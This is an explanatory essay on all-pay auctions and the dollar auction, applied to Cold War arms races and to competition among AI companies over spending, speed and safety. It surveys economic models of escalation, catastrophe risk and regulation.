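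Dechenaux, Kovenock and Lugovskyy (2003), in *A Comment on David and Goliath*, showed that Amaldoss and Jain's equilibrium is not always the only one, and that some of the others reverse the result. The example also has such an equilibrium, in which Goliath invests either 1 or 3 units and David invests either 0 or 2.

| Equilibrium | Goliath's average investment | David's average investment | Goliath wins | David wins |
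|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use every amount | 1.8 | 2.4 | 18% | 48% |
| Goliath uses 1 and 3, David uses 0 and 2 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 92% | 8% |

If the limit is 2 units instead of 3, only the first kind of equilibrium remains. Dechenaux and colleagues found that the set of equilibria in the original game also changes with the amounts that firms may invest. The experiment shows that subjects can behave roughly as one equilibrium predicts, but it does not establish that weaker firms generally invest more, because real research budgets are not restricted to three or four possible amounts.

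The step-by-step models have had partial support. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2001) tested the 1987 Harris and Vickers model and found that tied competitors invested more as they neared the end of the race. But investment rose with progress in general, for reasons Zizzo could not explain, so the finding may have little to do with being tied.

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) paired players at random and varied who started ahead and how far they had to go. Effort was highest among tied players, lower among leaders and lowest among followers, as Harris and Vickers predicted. Players who started behind were also less likely to win. Players invested significantly more after a round in which knowledge had spilled over.

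### The dollar auction

Economists who study arms races often start from the dollar auction, a party game that Shubik (1971) introduced in *The Dollar Auction game*. People bid openly for a dollar bill. The highest bidder gets the dollar, but the two highest bidders both pay their bids. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) quotes Shubik as saying that total payments of three to five dollars were "not uncommon".

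Suppose two people in a dollar auction have bid 95 cents and a dollar. The first will lose 95 cents by quitting, but only 5 cents by bidding $1.05 and winning. The second then faces the same choice. In a sealed all-pay auction, nobody would bid more than the prize is worth, because bidders decide on the whole amount at once. In the dollar auction, bidders must pay their earlier bids whether or not they raise, so they compare the prize only with the cost of the next raise.

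O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, solved the game for two players who know each other's budgets. He assumed that they don't collude or make threats, and that they don't bid when they would do equally well by not bidding. In his example, each player has $2.50 and bids rise in steps of five cents.

The solution works backwards from the budget. A bid of $2.50 wins, because nobody can top it. A player who has already bid $1.55 would pay another 95 cents to reach $2.50 and win the dollar. A rival who has bid $1.50 or less would gain nothing by doing so, and therefore loses to a bid of $1.55. Similarly, a player who has bid 60 cents would pay another 95 cents to reach $1.55. A rival who has not yet bid would have to bid at least $1.55 to win, which is more than the dollar is worth. The first player should therefore open at 60 cents and the other should not bid,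 which leaves the first with a profit of 40 cents.

O'Neill concluded that the dollar auction is "not innately a trap" and that it exploits some irrationality in the bidders. But his solution requires players to know the budgets very exactly. The opening bid is whatever remains above zero after subtracting 95 cents from the budget as many times as possible. With budgets of $2.85 the first player should open at 95 cents, and with budgets of $2.90 at only 5 cents. These budgets differ by less than 2%, and few governments know a rival's resources that precisely.

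Later work found several ways that escalation can still occur. Leininger (1989), in *Escalation and Cooperation in Conflict Situations*, found new bidding strategies in O'Neill's game. Waniek, Nieścieruk and colleagues (2015), in *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction*, report that these include equilibria in which the players randomise and the bidding escalates. They add that Demange (1992) obtained escalation by making the players uncertain of each other's strength. Their own study considers a player who follows O'Neill's advice without realising that the rival is spiteful, meaning that the rival also values the player's losses. With equal budgets, a strongly spiteful rival can almost always make the other player spend most of their budget, and still wins the dollar.

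O'Neill's reasoning also works backward from a last possible bid. *On the Rationality of Escalation* (2010) points out that if there is no limit, both players always quitting cannot be an equilibrium, because a player who was sure that the rival would quit could win by bidding once more.

Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, solved the game without budget limits and with every bidder paying, as the contenders in an arms race do. In one equilibrium, somebody bids five cents and nobody raises, because they all expect a costly fight if they do. In another, two bidders fight, and whoever is behind raises with 90% probability each time. Such a fight usually ends fairly soon, but about one in twenty costs the two bidders more than three dollars in total. There is a continuum of equilibria between these, and the seller's expected revenue is at most a dollar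 in all of them.

Ødegaard and Zheng therefore suggest that bidders may escalate because they fail to coordinate on one of the cheaper equilibria, which would not require anyone to be irrational. This could explain an occasional auction in which payments total five dollars, but it is harder to reconcile with Shubik's experience at parties if such totals really were common.

### Arming and war

Writers on the Cold War used the dollar auction to explain the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Neither government could get back what it had spent, and each had a reason to keep building so that its earlier spending would not be wasted. By the mid-1980s each side had more than 20,000 warheads. Ødegaard and Zheng give another example from the period, the race to build a supersonic airliner, in which the bidders were Britain, France, the United States and the Soviet Union.

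The comparison with an all-pay auction explains why an arms race is hard to stop, but it leaves out what the weapons do. In *Asymmetric all-pay auctions with spillovers*, Betto and Thomas (2024) offer a more general model that they apply to military conflict as well as research. Unlike in the ordinary all-pay auction, both sides' efforts can change what the prize is worth. Betto and Thomas prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium and show how to calculate it.

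For example, suppose two equal states fight over territory worth 100, and each unit the loser spent on arms destroys one unit of the territory's value. In equilibrium, each state spends 37 on average and never more than 63. Together they spend an average of 74 on arms, and the fighting destroys another 26. The losses still add up to the full value of the territory, but military budgets account for only about three quarters of them.

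Betto and Thomas also find that a side with higher costs can do better than a rival with lower ones, which cannot happen in the ordinary all-pay auction if the two value the prize equally. An ally who makes weapons cheaper for the weaker side may therefore leave that side worse off.

Even this model assumes that the loser gets nothing for its effort. But a state that falls behind in an arms race still has its weapons, which may deter its neighbours or be useful in another conflict. As with reusable research, this makes losing less harmful and so encourages both sides to spend more.

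The prize in a military arms race is also unclear. States arm for security as well as victory, and more than one state can be secure at once. If two rivals each need only enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack, both can stop when they have enough, and a rival's extra warheads need not matter. But if each sees the other's weapons as a threat, both can keep spending and end up less safe than before. Neither case has a single prize of known value, so nobody can calculate how much of it the spending dissipates.

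Arms can also make war more or less likely, and the military budget alone does not show which. An arsenal may deter an attack and spare both sides losses far greater than its price, even if nobody ever uses it, or it may frighten a rival into striking first and lead to losses far greater than its price.

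## The race to build advanced AI

People who see the AI boom as an all-pay auction usually start with how much companies spend. DeLong (2026), in *The Gonzo Size of the HyperScaler DataCenter Investment Boom*, compares the boom to a dollar auction. The largest technology companies already earn monopoly profits from their platforms and fear losing those profits if somebody else builds a better AI interface. DeLong also quotes the accounting professor Christian Leuz, who calls the boom a prisoner's dilemma because companies "have to invest when their competition invests".

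*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon expects capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The total of $720–740 billion is nearly three times the level of two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). In the third quarter, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

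Spending on this scale is consistent with both an all-pay auction for a very large prize and ordinary investment. A company without rivals would also build data centres if it had enough customers. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, found strong demand for AI in the October results of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Amazon. Nobody knows what the prize is worth, either. Spending $730 billion would dissipate all of a $730 billion prize, but only a tenth of a $7.3 trillion one.

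### The first formal model

Naudé and Dimitri were the first economists to model the AI race as an all-pay contest, in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2018; journal version 2020). The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle any problem a human can. Every team pays for its research, and at most one wins. Luck affects the outcome, as in a lottery contest, and the problem may prove too hard for any team.

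Suppose AGI is worth 100, and the stronger of two teams has at most a 50% chance of building it and the weaker at most a 40% chance. A team's actual chance is this maximum multiplied by its own spending and divided by total spending plus 8, where the 8 represents the difficulty of the research. Naudé and Dimitri assume that each team wants the highest possible chance of winning, provided it expects to break even. The stronger team breaks even when total spending reaches 42, and the weaker when it reaches 32. The stronger team therefore spends 42, and the weaker team would lose money by spending anything.

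Naudé and Dimitri conclude that only the most competitive teams will take part, probably no more than half a dozen. They welcome this because Armstrong and colleagues (2016) had found that more teams make a race more dangerous.

But the result depends on what the teams want. If the stronger team wants profit instead, it spends less, which gives its rival more reason to compete. In the example, the stronger team would spend 8 and the weaker team 24. If both want profit, they spend about 12 and 8, respectively. Naudé and Dimitri show that a profit-seeking leader can draw in a weaker team, so their model gives little reason to expect that only a few ordinary companies will compete.

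Naudé and Dimitri also consider an intermediate prize, for AI that is advanced but falls short of AGI. If this prize is worth 20 and the stronger team has at best a 50% chance of getting it, that team raises its spending from 42 to 52, but its chance of building AGI rises only from 42% to 43%. They argue that such prizes would improve the quality of research and make it harder for weaker teams to compete, but acknowledge that AGI would also become more likely, which makes public control more urgent.

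They propose three other policies:

- **Public procurement.** Governments could buy AI that meets safety requirements, and coordinate the companies developing it.
- **A tax on the winner.** The rate would be higher for a less friendly AGI. In the example, a tax of 84% would make even the stronger team give up.
- **Changes to patent law.** An AGI might produce inventions of its own, and patents on them would make winning even more valuable.

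The tax works only if the government can measure how friendly an AGI is and is still able to collect the money afterwards.

### Why companies may invest too much

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models a winner-take-most market, in which companies compete for a few dominant positions. Part of what each company gains by investing comes at its rivals' expense. Suppose a data centre costs 10 and brings its owner 12 in revenue, but 5 of that comes from customers who leave a rival. The owner makes a profit of 2, while the industry as a whole loses 3.

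The paper estimates that investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level under cautious assumptions, and about three times that level if demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract fewer new customers. The estimates use company accounts and disclosed deals, but they depend on the assumption that a few companies will take most of the market. They do not measure dissipation, since a company can invest 1.5 times the efficient amount and still make a profit.

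*The AI investment race* also finds that companies commit money early to get a head start, often by borrowing or through deals in which they own stakes in one another. This makes a bust more likely. AI hardware has few other uses, so if several companies had to sell it at the same time, prices would collapse and the losses could spread.

The BIS used similar modeling in its annual report and found, according to Fortune (2026), that the industry's total payoff, net of investment costs, falls as competition pushes spending up and could turn negative in adverse scenarios. This is consistent with the all-pay auction, in which bidders often lose money even though their expected payoff is never negative.

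### A danger that falls on everyone

In an ordinary all-pay auction, a bidder can avoid any loss by bidding zero. Most models of the AI race lack this feature, because an AI catastrophe would also harm companies that stayed out.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety reduces the risk of catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical market size, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

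Suppose, for example, that AGI is worth 100 to the company that builds it, but there is a 60% chance that it causes a catastrophe in which every company loses 100. Building it is then worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, so a company without rivals would not build it. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a company that stays out expects to lose 60, while one that builds it first expects to lose only 20, so winning is worth 40 more than losing. In an all-pay auction, two such companies would spend a combined 40 on average, and each would expect to lose 60, including its spending.

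Dziuda argues in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect AI companies whether or not they joined the race, so they may as well try to win. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan applies a related argument to the United States and China, which are both investing faster while acknowledging that AGI could be catastrophic.

Limiting the companies' resources does not always make the race safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but increase the danger only when the market is above the critical size. With fewer competitors, a richer company may spend enough of the extra money on safety to reduce the risk. A company that can credibly commit to moving slowly may also persuade its rivals to slow down.

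### When rivals cannot see each other stop

In the example above, neither company would build AGI if it were sure the other would not. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said such a deal would be hard to enforce.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study how two companies might stop racing without a deal. If each detects immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain point, because whoever stops first knows that the other will follow. If detection is slow, the company that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps going and the danger keeps growing. Each would therefore rather stop second, which turns the race into a war of attrition. If detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops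 and disaster is certain. In their numerical example, this equilibrium requires news of a stop to take, on average, at least 15 times as long to arrive as the disaster. But that example assumes that each company knows the other is rational. If each thinks it likely that the other will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster detection can also backfire, because a company then loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped.

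### How much faster does a race go?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs in a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. The labs finish in 18 months if they race, and in 69 months if a common rule sets the same share for all three to maximise their joint payoff.

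| | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule comes close to a complete pause in capability research. The labs still finish within six years because their computing power doubles every six months. The delay reduces the danger because safety research continues in the meantime.

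Gan's contest includes luck, so a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, whereas in an all-pay auction it would be certain to win. When all three labs are level, each wins a third of the time.

The model describes a hypothetical race. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research. He then calculates how strong the contest must be to make them choose that share. Impatience, and the fact that a lab that slows down alone removes only its own part of the danger, explain less than a tenth of the incentive to race that fast. The rest must come from the contest, so its large role follows partly from the assumed speed.

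The contest's share of the extra risk depends on how it is measured. Making the prize independent of speed removes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If each lab first has to count the full danger of its own research, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

Gan is less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about one lab slowing down alone. In Gan's model, if one lab adopts the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so labs in the model would race as fast as before.

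### An auction for safety

Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator use an all-pay auction to reward safety. Each company decides how much to spend on making its model safer, and the regulator bars any model below a minimum standard. It then pairs the remaining models at random and gives the company with the safer model in each pair a bonus, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Every company that meets the standard may sell its model, but none gets back what it spent on safety.

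If there is only a minimum standard, companies have no reason to exceed it. Suppose meeting the standard costs 40. A company that values access to the market at 60 spends exactly 40, and one that values it at 35 stays out. Adding a bonus worth 20 gives the first company a reason to spend more than 40, and the second company will enter if it expects to have more than a one in four chance of winning the bonus.

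In simulations, the auction raised safety by 20% and participation by 15% compared with a minimum standard alone. The simulations assume that spending more always makes a model safer and that the regulator can measure safety with a single score. If companies can raise the score without making their models safer, the auction will reward them for doing that.

### Is there a single prize?

The all-pay auction has one winner, but several AI labs sell competing models, and the lead changes often. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in late October 2026. About three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places. The Austrian Institute for International Affairs finds that open models, which anyone can download, consistently close the gap to the best models within months. If this continues, the leading lab gains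 a few months of higher sales rather than control of the market.

The strongest argument for a single prize is that the race is not over. Companies and customers can switch between models today, but a lab whose AI speeds up its own research may eventually pull so far ahead that nobody can catch up. RAND, a research organisation, describes how an early lead in AGI could become permanent if the leader keeps reinvesting what it gains from the technology. The lead has changed hands often so far, but that does not rule out a permanent lead later. Even oiip thinks the contest between the United States and China has a single winner.

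The model's result depends heavily on which view is right. Gan assumes that the winner gets half of the industry's value and that the labs share the rest equally. If the winner's prize is only a quarter of the total and all else is the same, the share of computing power that racing labs devote to capability research falls from 50% to about 8%.

DeLong's account suggests a third possibility, that each large company is mainly defending its own business. Google, for example, could protect its search profits without taking profits from Amazon. Several companies could then succeed at once, so comparing their combined spending with the value of one prize would make little sense.

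### Do the losers lose their money?

A company that falls behind can rent out or sell its data centres, so it loses less than it spent. As with reusable research, this encourages companies to spend more, and their combined budgets could exceed the value of the prize.

How much a loser recovers depends on why it lost. If it falls behind while demand for AI is high, rivals will want its data centres. If demand disappoints, many companies may try to sell specialised hardware at the same time, as *The AI investment race* warns, and even the company with the best model may lose money. In either case, the loser can't recover what it spent on salaries and electricity for an outdated model.

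### Does the highest spender win?

Amazon has the largest capital budget of the four companies, but none of its own models were among the leaders in the autumn rankings. DeLong guesses Anthropic's 2026 capital spending at only about $8 billion. His guesses are rough, since his figures for the four largest companies are about double what they have announced.

Capital budgets are also a poor measure of bids. Labs such as Anthropic rent much of their computing power, and cloud companies own stakes in some of the labs they serve. Part of Amazon's budget therefore pays for other companies' attempts to win. Adding the budgets of labs and cloud companies together could also count the same computing power twice.

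Apple is far behind in AI software, and DeLong thinks it is spending only about $18 billion. He thinks Apple's lag explains its low bid, rather than the reverse, because Apple has no AI service to run in data centres and so spends little on them.

Spending can matter a great deal without guaranteeing a win, and dissipation can be full even when luck plays some part. The rankings therefore can't rule out full dissipation. They also can't show how decisive spending is, because they cover only a few labs in a race that nobody has yet won.
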